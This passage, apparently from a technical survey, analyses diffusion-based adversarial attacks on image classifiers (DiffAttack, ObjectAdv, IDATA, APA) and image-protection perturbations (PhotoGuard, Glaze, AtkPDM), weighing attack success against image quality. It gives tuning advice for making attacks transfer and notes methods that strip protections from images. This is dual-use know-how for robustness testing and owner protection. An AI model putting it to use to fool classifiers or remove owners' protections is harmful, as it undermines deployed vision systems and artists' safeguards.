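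At a strong setting, the attack fooled ResNet-50 every time with or without a carrier. The subject's similarity to its unattacked version, measured with DINOv3 image features, was 0.79 without a carrier and 0.93 or 0.98 with one, depending on the version of the attack. But these carriers belonged to the target class. If the target label is "fire engine", the attack puts a fire engine in the background. The classifier is then partly right, and the picture no longer meets the formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, which requires exactly one correct label.

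Most of the transfer to other classifiers also comes from showing the target class. The target was among these classifiers' top five predictions for 34% to 55% of images whose carrier showed the target class, 3% to 7% of images whose carrier showed another class, and 2% of images with no carrier. In 5,398 of 5,400 images, most annotators still chose the original subject as the main one. However, the method replaces the rest of the scene, so it suits testers who only need to preserve the subject.

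### ObjectAdv

ObjectAdv confines the attack to the object and changes the text prompt to make up for the lost strength. It makes a hard mask for each word of the class name and combines them, so the mask for "monarch butterfly" covers everything that either word picks out. DiffAttack applies its mask to the finished picture, but ObjectAdv applies it to the latent:

$$z^* \leftarrow M\odot z^* + (1-M)\odot z$$

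Here z is the original latent and z* is the altered one. ObjectAdv mixes the self-attention and cross-attention maps in the same way. The background therefore comes from the generator's reconstruction, including its compression errors. The decoder can also spread changes a short distance past the mask's edge.

The attack uses the true class name as the prompt during the early denoising steps, which fix the layout, then switches to a related class name chosen by ChatGPT-4. Zhao and colleagues call this a synonym, but their example replaces "lorikeet" with "cockatoo", a different bird. Using "cockatoo" from the start deformed the bird. Using "lorikeet" throughout produced a better-looking picture, but the attack failed. Switching partway kept the bird's shape and still fooled the classifier.

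This could change the correct label, because a cockatoo prompt pushes the late details towards a cockatoo.

The listed settings also don't make clear how to reproduce the attack's early stage. The paper describes this stage as starting from pure noise, but it lists only five inversion steps out of 50, and the attack itself uses the last five. If the inversion stops there, no steps are left for the early stage.

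Attacking only one region can leave a visible seam around it. ObjectAdv handles this with another loss.

1. Enlarge the mask a little, so that it covers the border.
2. Within the enlarged mask, compare the altered self-attention maps with the originals. Use a Fourier transform to keep only the broad differences and drop the fine ones.
3. Mark the places where broad differences remain, and fill small gaps to get a new mask M′.
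4. Penalise the differences between the two sets of self-attention maps inside M′:

$$L_{edge} = \left|M' \odot (S - S^*)\right|$$

S and S* are the original and altered self-attention maps. The paper calls this an edge smoother, but it is a second self-attention loss rather than a blur along the seam. It is concentrated where the attack has changed the maps most broadly.

At each denoising step, the regional version of Diff-PGD, by Xue and colleagues, replaces everything outside the mask with the original image, noised to the same level. The generator then fills in the masked region to match its surroundings, and the pixels outside it stay unchanged.

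ObjectAdv's ablation covers the mask, the prompt switch and the edge loss, with ResNet-50 as the classifier under attack:

| Version | Success on ResNet-50 | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt switch only | 99.7% | 42.3 |
| Prompt switch and edge loss, no mask | 99.5% | 39.6 |
| Mask and edge loss | 93.8% | 24.8 |
| Mask and prompt switch | 99.4% | 30.5 |
| All three | 99.2% | 26.8 |

(The second row comes from a separate comparison of masks, where Zhao and colleagues describe it only as the attack without a mask. The FIDs are far below the 57.8 that unaltered photographs score in the DiffAttack paper, so they must use a different reference set.)

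The edge loss lowers FID by 3.7 points and the attack success rate by 0.2 points. The prompt switch raises the success rate by 5.4 points and FID by 2.0. Adding the mask lowers FID by 12.8 points and the success rate by only 0.3.

But all these success rates are for the surrogate, where DiffAttack's mask also barely lowered its success rate. On the five other classifiers, ObjectAdv succeeds 45.3% of the time on average, which is better than DiffAttack with its mask but worse than DiffAttack without it. Zhao and colleagues don't report how well ObjectAdv transfers without its mask. Judging by DiffAttack, the mask may well lower ObjectAdv's success rate on those classifiers by far more than 0.3 points.

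When Zhao and colleagues replaced ObjectAdv's own mask with a more exact outline from SAM, a general segmentation model, the attack's success rate fell to 96.2% and FID rose to 30.4. DiffAttack's mask lowered success further, to 90.3%, with an FID of 30.0. ObjectAdv's mask may work better because it includes some useful surroundings, or because it is a better size.

### IDATA's two copies of the latent

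IDATA, the 2026 attack by Pan and colleagues, can change any part of the picture because it uses no mask, but it alters only the coarse part of the latent.

To save memory, IDATA rebuilds the intermediate latents instead of storing them, which requires steps that it can reverse exactly. Ordinary DDIM steps don't allow this, so IDATA keeps two copies of the latent, x and y, and uses each one to predict the noise in the other. One denoising step begins with

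$$u^x = a\,z_t^x + b\,e(z_t^y), \qquad u^y = a\,z_t^y + b\,e(u^x)$$

where e is the network's noise prediction, and a and b come from the noise schedule. To reverse this, the attack uses u^x to compute e(u^x), which gives z_t^y. It then uses z_t^y to compute e(z_t^y), which gives z_t^x. Every prediction it needs is at a point it already knows.

Each step ends by mixing a little of each copy into the other (7% in the chosen setting), and IDATA can also reverse this mixing exactly. Pan and colleagues adapted the scheme from EDICT, an image-editing method. It needs two noise predictions per step, and more when it rebuilds the latents, so it probably takes more time but uses less memory.

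### Changing only the coarse part

To separate coarse from fine, IDATA applies a Haar wavelet transform to the noisy latent. The transform takes each 2×2 block of numbers (a, b, c, d) and computes one low-frequency number,

$$\ell = \frac{a+b+c+d}{2}$$

and three high-frequency numbers that record how the four differ. The attack changes ℓ, leaves the other three alone and transforms back. If the block is (1, 2, 3, 4), then ℓ is 5. Raising ℓ to 5.2 gives (1.1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.1), so all four numbers move together and the differences between them stay the same.

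Each block corresponds to 16×16 pixels. For a 224×224-pixel picture, the attack can adjust 784 low-frequency numbers in each copy, instead of all 3,136 numbers in the latent.

The ablation tests the two parts of the method separately:

| Two-copy inversion | Low-frequency limit | Average success | LPIPS | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.1% | 0.162 | 37.9 GB |
| No | Yes | 64.4% | 0.143 | 37.9 GB |
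| Yes | No | 67.3% | 0.159 | 13.1 GB |
| Yes | Yes | 65.0% | 0.138 | 13.1 GB |

The inversion saves memory and hardly affects the other results. The low-frequency limit lowers LPIPS by 12% to 13% and success by 2.3 to 2.7 points. That drop in success is 4% to 5% of the attack's effect, once the 10.6% of unaltered images that classifiers already mislabel is subtracted from the success rate. This is a much smaller reduction than DiffAttack's mask causes, although the two papers measure the benefit differently and IDATA's loss already penalises LPIPS.

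Pan and colleagues claim that limiting the change to low frequencies improves transfer, but success fell in both comparisons. The limit might still give more transfer for the same visible change. Testing this would require strengthening the low-frequency attack until its LPIPS matched that of the unlimited attack.

The limit may also work partly by making the change smaller. IDATA changes each number in ℓ by 0.01 in each of 20 rounds, for a total of at most 0.2. With the usual Haar scaling, that changes each number in the latent by at most 0.1. Without the limit, the same step size could change each number by up to 0.2. Halving the largest possible change could by itself lower both LPIPS and attack success. A tester could check this by running the unlimited attack with a step of 0.005.

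### Do coarse changes preserve the content?

Pan and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the low or high frequencies alone. They concluded that low frequencies carry the global structure, the shapes of objects and the core meaning, while high frequencies carry local texture that loses its meaning as the noise increases. They see this as a reason to attack the low frequencies, because different classifiers probably rely on the same broad features.

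Low frequencies carry the structure and shape that most content terms try to protect, which is a reason to leave them alone, yet IDATA puts its whole change there. The LPIPS penalty, small steps and moderate inversion depth most likely keep the layout in place, while the low-frequency limit mainly prevents grain. In the paper's examples, low-frequency changes produced smooth patterns, while high-frequency and unlimited changes produced fine noise and a higher LPIPS.

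Restricting the change to coarse detail protects fine detail indirectly, because the limit applies only to the noisy latent. The generator then runs twenty denoising steps, which can turn a broad shift into new edges or texture, so the finished picture may also differ from the original in fine detail.

*Latent Transfer Attack* describes an attack that blurs the change to the latent with a small Gaussian filter every ten rounds. One blur reduces a checkerboard pattern to about a third of its strength and leaves a uniform shift unchanged. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, blurring lowered LPIPS from 0.369 to 0.204 and average success from 96.8% to 82.0%. Success fell less, from 98.1% to 90.3%, when the attack also trained on randomly resized and cropped pictures.

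*Latent Transfer Attack* attributes its strong transfer to low-frequency changes, but making the changes smoother weakened the transfer. As with IDATA, this result is hard to interpret because smoothing also makes the changes smaller.

Coarse changes can also be easy to see. In a small study for the same paper, eight people judged whether single pictures were original or modified. They took 91.5% of unaltered photographs for originals, compared with 57% of DiffAttack's pictures and only 19% of Latent Transfer Attack's. Latent Transfer Attack's changes were the most concentrated in low frequencies of all the attacks analysed. But they were also large, with an LPIPS of 0.235 in the default version, which is probably why people noticed them.

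## Setting the balance between content and success

Whichever control an attack uses, someone has to choose its strength. If the control is too strong, the classifiers keep giving the right label, and if it is too weak, the picture changes more than necessary.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) treat every attack as an attempt to minimise both the size of the change to the picture and a loss that is high when the classifier is right. A larger change usually makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer, so no single picture minimises both. An attack therefore has to minimise a weighted sum of the two, or fix one and minimise the other.

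### A fixed weight or a fixed limit

A simplified example shows how these options differ. Suppose the surrogate mislabels a photograph once its loss rises by 3. A change of size d raises the loss by 2d for photograph A and by 6d for photograph B, so B is easier to attack. With a content term of d² and a weight of λ, the attack maximises 2d − λd² for A and 6d − λd² for B. The best value of d is 1/λ for A and 3/λ for B.

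| Setting | Change to A | Change to B | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | B only |
| Weight of 2/3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Both |
| Limit of 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | B only |
| Limit of 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Both |
| Smallest change that works | 1.5 | 0.5 | Both |

With a fixed weight, the amount of change varies between photographs, and those that need less change get more. B needs a third as much change as A but gets three times as much. Lowering the weight until the attack on A succeeds pushes the change in B to 4.5, nine times what it needs. A fixed limit sets the same maximum change for both, but the attack may succeed on one and fail on the other.

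Real losses aren't linear, but cross-entropy keeps rising after the label has flipped, so the attack probably does change photographs that are easy to attack more than it needs to. A set made with a fixed weight can therefore have a reasonable average LPIPS and still contain some badly altered pictures. A set made with a fixed limit is more even, but if the tester keeps only the successes, it leaves out the photographs that were too hard to attack within that limit.

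The last row of the table describes minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that works on each image. Older ones use a weighted loss and have to tune the weight. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) replaces the weight with a limit on the size of the change that adapts to the image, and reports that this takes many fewer steps. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), the attack starts with no change and no limit. Each round moves the image towards a wrong label and reduces the limit if the image fools the classifier.

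This method alters pixels, but a tester could shrink a limit on latent changes or on LPIPS in the same way. The drawback is that a picture just past the surrogate's decision boundary may not fool other classifiers. Requiring the wrong class to lead the correct one by a set margin would help, and each photograph would still get its own limit.

The size of a fixed limit can also determine what a test appears to show. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked ten ImageNet classifiers by robustness to pixel attacks. When they moved away from the usual L∞ limit, every classifier moved at least two places in the ranking. They recommend measuring accuracy over the whole range of limits, which for a latent attack would mean repeating the test with several bounds.

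### What DiffAttack's weights mean

DiffAttack weights its attack loss by 10, its cross-attention loss by 10,000 and its self-attention loss by 100. These weights mostly reflect the units of each loss. For example, a squared pixel error is 65,025 times as large on a scale of 0 to 255 as on a scale of 0 to 1, so it needs 1/65,025 of the weight to have the same effect.

It is better to compare the lengths of the weighted losses' gradients, which measure how strongly each loss pulls on the latent. It is best to measure them several rounds into the attack. In the first round, the altered latent and the fixed copy are identical, so the self-attention loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, and it can't restrain the attack until the picture starts to change.

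In DiffAttack, only the ratios between the three loss weights matter much. The AdamW optimiser divides the gradient for each value it adjusts by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so multiplying all three weights by ten has almost no effect.

In Chen and colleagues' parameter sweeps for DiffAttack, raising the weight of the attack loss helped until the improvement became negligible, so they settled on 10. This is probably because, once the attack loss dominates the gradient, extra weight changes neither the direction of a step nor its size. They chose 10,000 and 100 for the other two losses as compromises between transfer and imperceptibility.

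Fixed weights aren't the only possibility. People who train one network for several tasks face the same problem, and some of them adjust the balance during training. A method called GradNorm changes the weights as it goes so that no task's gradient dominates. Another, PCGrad, looks for conflicts in direction. If a is the direction that helps the attack, c is the direction that restores the content, and their dot product is negative, PCGrad replaces a with

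$$a' = a - \frac{a\cdot c}{\|c\|^2}\,c$$

For a = (1, 2) and c = (1, −1), this gives a′ = (1.5, 1.5), which is perpendicular to c and so no longer directly opposes it.

*Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026), a paper on protecting images from several generators at once, gives two reasons to doubt that such methods suit adversarial attacks. The methods add computation to each of dozens of rounds, and they assume that the aims are basically compatible. If the aims aren't compatible, the result may be a poor compromise. In a diffusion-based attack, the extra computation could be considerable, because getting a separate gradient for each loss means backpropagating through the denoising steps more than once.

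### DiffAttack's other settings

Chen and colleagues also varied the guidance scale, the number of rounds and the number of sampler steps.

| Setting | Chosen value | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance scale | 2.5 | A higher scale improves transfer and worsens the picture. Going from 1.0 to 2.5 greatly increases attack success and changes FID only slightly. |
| Rounds | 30 | More rounds increase attack success but worsen the picture and take longer. |
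| Sampler steps, with 5 inverted | 20 | The number strongly affects both transfer and imperceptibility. |

All three affect the balance between content and success, though none looks like a content weight. A tester who doubles both the weight of the self-attention loss and the number of rounds may get much the same pictures as before.

The guidance scale result is the most useful here because it shows that the trade-off between attack success and image quality isn't constant. Between 1.0 and 2.5, the attack became much more successful with only a small loss of quality. Every setting is worth checking for a similar range before accepting a worse picture.

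When Chen and colleagues chose settings from their sweeps, they judged transfer by the average accuracy of the target models. Someone attacking an unknown classifier couldn't do that, so the published figures may slightly overstate how well the attack transfers. A tester can avoid this by choosing settings with one group of classifiers and reporting results on another.

Sweeps also take time. DiffAttack needs about 30 seconds and 14 gigabytes of memory per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, while simple pixel attacks need 0.2 seconds. Testing one DiffAttack setting on a thousand photographs takes more than eight hours, but a hundred photographs are enough to rule out bad settings and take 50 minutes.

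### Ten times the learning rate

The clearest example of a bad balance comes from a test in which DiffAttack had to make a classifier give one particular wrong label. Chen and colleagues used VGG-19 as the surrogate, dropped the cross-attention loss and tried two learning rates.

| Learning rate | Success on VGG-19 | Average success on ten other classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (default) | 61.4% | 0.1% | 74.7 |
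| 0.1 | 99.8% | 3.7% | 147.2 |

The higher rate gained 38 points on the surrogate but fewer than 4 on the other classifiers. It also raised the FID from about 75 to about 147, compared with 57.8 for unaltered photographs. An FID of 147 is far worse than the 97.9 that DiffAttack had with ten inverted steps and no other control. Chen and colleagues concede that the improvement may not mean much at this image quality.

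The self-attention loss apparently still had the same weight, but it didn't prevent the damage. The small step size had done most to preserve the picture. AdamW changes each number in the latent by at most roughly the learning rate in each round. Over 30 rounds, a number can move by about 0.3 at a learning rate of 0.01, and by about 3 at 0.1, while the numbers have a standard deviation of only about 1. The default settings therefore limit how far the latent can move, although this limit doesn't appear in the loss formula.

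This test is an extreme case, because making other classifiers agree on one chosen wrong label is very hard. The best pixel attack in the comparison managed it only 0.6% of the time. A stronger push probably improves transfer more when any wrong label will do. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge an attack by its success on the surrogate, which was nearly perfect here even though the pictures were badly degraded.

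### APA's first stage

Jiang and colleagues introduced APA (Adversary Preferences Alignment) in June 2025 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference later that year. It is named after preference alignment, which means adjusting a generator to produce pictures that people like. APA uses the preferences of an attacker, who wants the picture to look like the original and also to fool classifiers. Optimising for both goals at once damages the picture, and Jiang and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which an optimiser raises its total score by a shortcut.

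To avoid this, APA's first stage trains the generator on the photograph without a classifier. Retraining the whole denoising network on one image would be slow and could erase much of what it learned in earlier training. APA instead uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A 320×320 matrix has 102,400 entries, while a 320×4 matrix and a 4×320 matrix together have 2,560.

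The obvious way to train the add-on would be to run all the denoising steps, compare the result with the photograph and adjust. APA uses a cheaper substitute, which is the generator's ordinary training objective applied to a single picture:

$$R_s = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left\| \varepsilon - e_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t, t, c) \right\|^2$$

Each training step adds random noise ε to the photograph's latent, up to a random level t. The network, with its own weights θ and the add-on Δθ, predicts that noise from the noisy latent and the prompt c. Training improves this prediction by changing only the add-on.

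To see why this protects the picture, suppose the network had learned the photograph perfectly. Its guess at the clean latent would then always be z₀, even if the attack had added a change δ to the noisy latent. The network would treat δ as more noise to remove. After one DDIM step, what remained of the change would be

$$\delta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This change shrinks at every step and is almost zero by the end, but in the ACA paper's estimate, the same change grows by a factor of 14.6. A real add-on falls between the two. Jiang and colleagues show examples in which a fine-tuned generator keeps the picture recognisable after random or adversarial noise.

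### APA's second stage

The second stage attacks the inverted latent. Its main update is the same as ACA's, except that the bound is 0.4 instead of 0.1. The attack takes ten steps of 0.04, which add up to 0.4, so the bound never clips the perturbation. Raising it would have no effect without more or larger steps.

APA adds two techniques to improve the attack. The first, step-by-step guidance, also shifts the predicted noise during the last ten denoising steps, in a direction that raises the surrogate's loss. Classifiers handle half-noisy pictures badly, so the attack gives the surrogate a cleaned-up estimate mixed with the original latent, using more of the original at noisier steps. The bound of 0.4 applies to the starting latent, so it doesn't limit these later shifts.

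The second technique, diffusion augmentation, is meant to help the attack transfer to other models. The attack averages the finished picture with estimates from earlier denoising steps, applies random padding, resizing and brightness changes, and uses the average gradient over all these versions. A change that works on every version is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of the surrogate model.

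There are two versions of the whole attack. APA-SG uses ACA's skip gradient with 50 denoising steps. APA-GC uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others, and it shortens the sampler to ten steps to save time. The ablation uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Step-by-step guidance | Augmentation | Gradient | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on nine others |
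|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Skip | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| Yes | No | Skip | 99.7% | 54.9% |
| No | Yes | Skip | 92.1% | 62.4% |
| Yes | Yes | Skip | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Checkpointing | 99.7% | 88.0% |

Guidance alone raises transfer by 6.6 points and augmentation alone raises it by 14.1. Together they raise it by 27.0, more than the sum of their separate gains. Augmentation alone lowers success on the surrogate by almost 5 points, as expected if it stops the attack from relying on the surrogate's peculiarities. The table doesn't report picture quality, so how much each technique alters the picture's content is unknown.

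The added time comes mainly from fine-tuning for each photograph. The attack itself does not necessarily take longer than DiffAttack. DiffAttack runs 30 rounds of five denoising steps, or 150 in all. APA-GC runs ten rounds of ten steps, or 100 in all, but it has to recompute many of them, and the guidance adds more work. APA-SG runs 500 steps in all.

A tester can reuse the fine-tuning for several attacks on the same photograph. The code page *APA*, by deep-kaixun, has separate scripts for the two stages, and the first stage doesn't use a surrogate. One add-on per photograph should therefore work with every surrogate and every second-stage setting.

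### The evidence that the aims conflict

To test the claim about joint optimisation, Jiang and colleagues built a one-stage version of APA. They removed the fine-tuning and added a content term to the attack:

$$R_a - \lambda\,\|z_0 - \bar z_0\|_2$$

R_a is the surrogate's loss, z₀ is the photograph's latent and z̄₀ is the latent after denoising. Increasing λ raised the structural similarity to the original but lowered the average success rate. The two-stage version reportedly comes closer to Pareto optimality, where neither similarity nor success can improve without worsening the other.

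The comparison with the two-stage version is better evidence that the optimiser was taking a shortcut than the falling success rate is. It suggests that joint optimisation missed pictures that were better on both content and success. The falling success rate alone shows only a trade-off, which any effective content term would produce.

Even so, the one-stage version was not the strongest possible baseline. It measured content by a plain distance between latents, which is crude, and IDATA's perceptual distance might have done better. The two-stage version also fine-tuned its generator on each photograph, so some of its advantage may come from that extra information about the picture rather than from separating the two aims. Testing a one-stage attack with the same fine-tuning would distinguish these explanations.

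Wang and colleagues, who presented HAM in January 2026, also describe optimisation in earlier attacks as unstable, but they attribute this to the text prompts.

### Does separating the stages remove the trade-off?

Fine-tuning the add-on seems to move the trade-off and make it less severe. Without any training, the picture would drift as it does in ACA. If the add-on were perfectly trained, denoising would remove any change to the starting latent, and the attack would have to rely on the guidance alone. The length of the fine-tuning therefore acts as a content weight, although it is not part of the attack's objective.

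The ablation suggests that the first stage, fine-tuning, weakens the attack, and that the guidance and augmentation more than make up for it. The simplest version tested, which combines fine-tuning with an attack much like ACA's, transfers 48.3% of the time. In the same paper and with the same surrogate, ACA reaches 59.5%, despite a bound a quarter as large. The two differ in other details as well, so the 11-point gap is only a rough indication of the effect of fine-tuning.

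The second stage still damages the picture. After fine-tuning alone, the reconstructed photographs have a structural similarity of 0.85 to the originals, and classifiers mislabel 7.6% of them, compared with 6.8% of the originals. The attack lowers the similarity to 0.67 for APA-SG and 0.69 for APA-GC. Extending the guidance to more denoising steps raises the success rate further but worsens the pictures, so Jiang and colleagues again compromised, choosing ten steps.

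The same pattern appears when the attack alters the prompt's embedding instead of the latent. APA-GC's LPIPS improves greatly, from 0.23 to 0.09, but its average success falls from 88.0% to 62.1%. This 26-point drop suggests that the two stages have not removed the conflict between content and success.

But some improvements in attack success don't seem to damage the picture more. APA-GC transfers better than APA-SG by 12.7 points and has a slightly lower LPIPS (0.23 against 0.25), probably because its more accurate gradient puts less of the change into things that don't affect the classifier. Although APA's bound is four times as large as ACA's, both versions of APA have a lower LPIPS than ACA's 0.37, so the fine-tuning appears to preserve the picture well.

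### Signs of a bad balance

If the pictures are almost unchanged and the surrogate still labels them correctly, the content weight is too high or the bound is too small. Before changing either, a tester should check whether the code sums or averages the content term. With APA, the fine-tuning may have run too long, in which case a shorter run would help more than a stronger attack.

If the surrogate's prediction changes early and the picture keeps getting worse, the attack has too many rounds or too large a step. Saving the picture after every round adds little overhead and lets the tester choose the earliest one with enough margin. Cinà and colleagues found that many attack programs return only the last image, which isn't always the best one.

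When an attack fools its surrogate almost every time but transfers poorly, augmentation like APA's or a second surrogate is a better remedy than a stronger attack. The VGG-19 test shows that more strength is not what such an attack needs, while adding a second surrogate improved DiffAttack's transfer without harming its images.

A typical fault of a fixed weight is that it can leave a few pictures badly distorted while the average looks fine. The distortion is visible only in the individual LPIPS scores, so the tester should check the worst tenth of the set as well as the mean. Setting a limit for each image, or running fewer rounds on the distorted ones, is better than raising the weight for every photograph, which would weaken the attack on the difficult ones.

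A setting may also have no effect because something else is limiting the change, most often the step size multiplied by the number of rounds. Counting how many of the latent's values end at the bound shows whether this is the case. If few do, the bound isn't what limits the change.

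## Keeping a photograph intact when the alteration protects its owner

People also alter images adversarially to protect them. An illustrator may want to stop an image generator from copying her style, or a photographer may want to stop a chatbot from working out where he took a picture. The altered version goes online, so the owner compares it with the original and may refuse to post it if anything looks wrong.

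Protecting a photograph has stricter requirements than testing a model's robustness. A tester can use an altered picture of a tow truck even if the street has changed, as long as people still see a tow truck, and can discard pictures that come out badly. The photograph's owner wants the same truck on the same street, needs the protection to work on that one picture, and can't strengthen it in copies other people have already saved.

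### Which part of the generator to disrupt

Someone who edits a photograph with Stable Diffusion typically encodes it into a latent, adds noise to the latent and denoises it with a new prompt. A protective change to the photograph can disrupt the encoder, the denoising network or its attention layers.

PhotoGuard, one of the first such tools, has one version for the encoder and another for the whole editing process. Peng, Liao and colleagues, in their slides for *Pixel Is Not A Barrier*, write the two as

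$$\delta_{enc} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\| E(x+\delta) - z_{targ} \right\|^2$$

$$\delta_{diff} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\| f(x+\delta) - x_{targ} \right\|^2$$

E is the encoder, f is the complete edit, x_targ is a target picture and z_targ is its latent. The first version pulls the photograph's latent towards the target's, so that the edit starts from the wrong picture. The second needs gradients through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Attacking only the encoder needs much less memory. The method in *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024) uses 3.39% of the model's parameters.

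AdvDM targets the denoising network by changing the photograph to raise the generator's ordinary training loss, which is the error in its noise prediction. APA's first stage instead changes the generator to lower that error.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Step Vulnerability Guided Mean Fluctuation Adversarial Attack against Conditional Diffusion Models*, shift the average of the predicted noise instead:

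$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left\| \mu\big(e(x_t, t, c+\delta)\big) \right\|$$

Here c is the photograph the generator is conditioned on, μ takes the mean, and η is the pixel limit. The method uses the mean because a 10% shift in the mean of the starting noise was enough to make a diffusion model produce a blank image.

Their attack also concentrates on the most vulnerable denoising steps. An error at a noisier step grows more by the end, with the same factor of 1/√ᾱ that Chen and colleagues estimated for ACA. But the network is harder to disturb at noisier steps. In the fit by Yu and colleagues, the shift at the noisiest step is about a fifth of the shift at the cleanest one.

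Other methods disturb cross-attention, so that the prompt no longer connects to the right part of the picture, or self-attention, as *Structure Disruption* does.

Ideally the damage appears only in the edited picture. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* (2024) describes a lattice texture across edits of photographs protected with a version of AdvDM. Edits of photographs protected with other methods showed noise, blur or traces of the target picture. In one edit, a cake turned into a head with candles burning above it.

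PhotoGuard and the attack by Yu and colleagues both keep the protected photograph close to the original by limiting how much each pixel value can change. This produces the grain that diffusion-based attacks try to avoid, and an owner may well notice it in a photograph's clear sky.

### Glaze's limit on LPIPS

*Glaze* (2023) describes a tool that protects an artist's style and limits the visible change with LPIPS instead. It first redraws the artwork in a different style T, such as Van Gogh's, with the same subject and composition. Then it looks for a small change δ, called a cloak, that makes the original resemble the redrawn version to the generator's feature extractor Φ:

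$$\min_{\delta} \left\| \Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(\Omega(x,T)) \right\|_2^2 + \alpha \max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta) - p,\, 0\big)$$

Ω(x,T) is the redrawn version, p is the limit and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. Because the two pictures show the same things, the cloak uses most of the permitted change to alter style and little of it to move objects.

Glaze applies no penalty until LPIPS exceeds the limit p. With p = 0.05, the penalty is zero at an LPIPS of 0.04 and 0.01α at 0.06. IDATA, by contrast, penalises every increase in LPIPS. Because Glaze's penalty doesn't favour smaller changes below the limit, most cloaks probably end up close to it, even on artworks where a smaller change would have been enough.

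To test the cloaks, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on cloaked artworks and asked artists whether the protection had worked. The artists rated it successful 4.6% of the time without a cloak, and 93.3%, 95.9% and 96.1% of the time with cloaks at limits of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers also showed 1,156 artists pairs of original and cloaked artworks and asked whether they would post the cloaked one. More than 92% were willing at 0.05, but only about a third were at 0.2.

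Tightening the limit from 0.2 to 0.05 reduced protection by 2.8 points and made the result acceptable to nearly everyone, which is one of the best trade-offs among all the content controls. Tightening it further to 0.03 raised willingness only to 94.3%. However, the artists looked at randomly chosen pairs and might be fussier about their own work. They may also be unusually tolerant, since over 80% said that they already used watermarks or reduced the resolution of what they posted.

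### AtkPDM's separate autoencoder

Some diffusion models work directly on pixels and have no encoder to attack. *Pixel is a Barrier* (2024) reports that every protection it tested, all designed for latent diffusion models, failed against pixel models. Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) responded with AtkPDM in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, the paper the slides are based on.

AtkPDM attacks the features in the middle of the denoising network. The stronger version for image quality, AtkPDM+, also borrows Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which the attacked model doesn't use, and alters the photograph's latent z rather than its pixels. With D for the decoder and x′ = D(z), it solves

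$$\max_z \; W_2\big(U(x_t),\, U(x'_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\ell W_2\big(\phi_\ell(x),\, \phi_\ell(x')\big) \le \delta$$

U gives the middle features for a noisy picture, and φ_ℓ gives the features in layer ℓ of VGG-16, an ordinary image classifier. δ is now the limit, and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which here compares the means and covariances of two sets of features.

Each round has two parts:

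1. Add noise to the original and to the altered picture, and move the latent one step in the direction that pushes their middle features apart.
2. If the altered picture is now too far from the original in the classifier's features, move the latent back until it is within the limit.

If AtkPDM+ alters the picture beyond its limit, it has to undo the excess before it can attack again, unlike an attack that uses a weighted sum. This limit applies to the finished picture, whereas ACA's applies to the latent. At the end, AtkPDM+ keeps the alteration only on the main object, so the background stays as it was.

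Shih and colleagues tested 30 pictures for each of three pixel models. They edited the original and protected versions of each picture with the same random noise and compared the two edits with CLIP, a network that turns pictures into comparable features. A similarity of 1 means the protection had no effect.

| Pictures | LPIPS, AtkPDM | LPIPS, AtkPDM+ | Similarity of edits, AtkPDM | Similarity of edits, AtkPDM+ |
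|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Cats | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Faces | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Working in the autoencoder's latent space cuts LPIPS by half to two thirds, but it also removes about half of the measured protection. The gap between the similarity and 1 shrinks from 0.19 to 0.08 on cats and from 0.38 to 0.20 on faces. Shih and colleagues say the protection is only slightly affected, which seems generous. The paper doesn't vary δ, so this comparison is the closest thing to a measurement of how much a tighter limit would weaken the protection.

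Still, both versions do much better than the older method Diff-Protect, which badly distorted the picture (LPIPS of 0.67 to 0.91) and hardly protected it (edits with a similarity of 0.91 to 0.96). Even AtkPDM+ has a higher LPIPS than the 0.05 that most artists accepted from Glaze, though the pictures and possibly the LPIPS settings differ.

### Whether protection survives ordinary processing

Websites shrink and compress uploaded pictures, and someone who wants to copy a protected picture can process it further. In Glaze's own tests, artists still rated the protection successful at least 87.4% of the time after added noise or JPEG compression, and at least 85.3% of the time when the copier also tried to repair the quality afterwards. But the artists also counted a poor imitation as successful protection, and compression makes imitations worse. These figures therefore don't show that the cloak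 itself survived, though that may not matter to someone protecting their work.

Removing the protection matters more when it doesn't spoil the picture. *Pixel is a Barrier* proposes doing this with a strong pixel diffusion model and reports that the method gets past almost all existing protections.

In the 2025 tests by Shih and colleagues, processing the pictures did not weaken AtkPDM+'s protection. On churches, the similarity between edits was 0.81 without processing (lower is better for the owner). It was 0.79 after heavy JPEG compression (quality 25), 0.79 after cropping a fifth of the picture and enlarging the rest, and 0.80 after cleaning with Stable Diffusion. However, compression and cropping can also change the edit of an unprotected photograph, and the comparison does not control for this. The tests also leave out cleaning with a pixel model, the method *Pixel is a Barrier* recommends.

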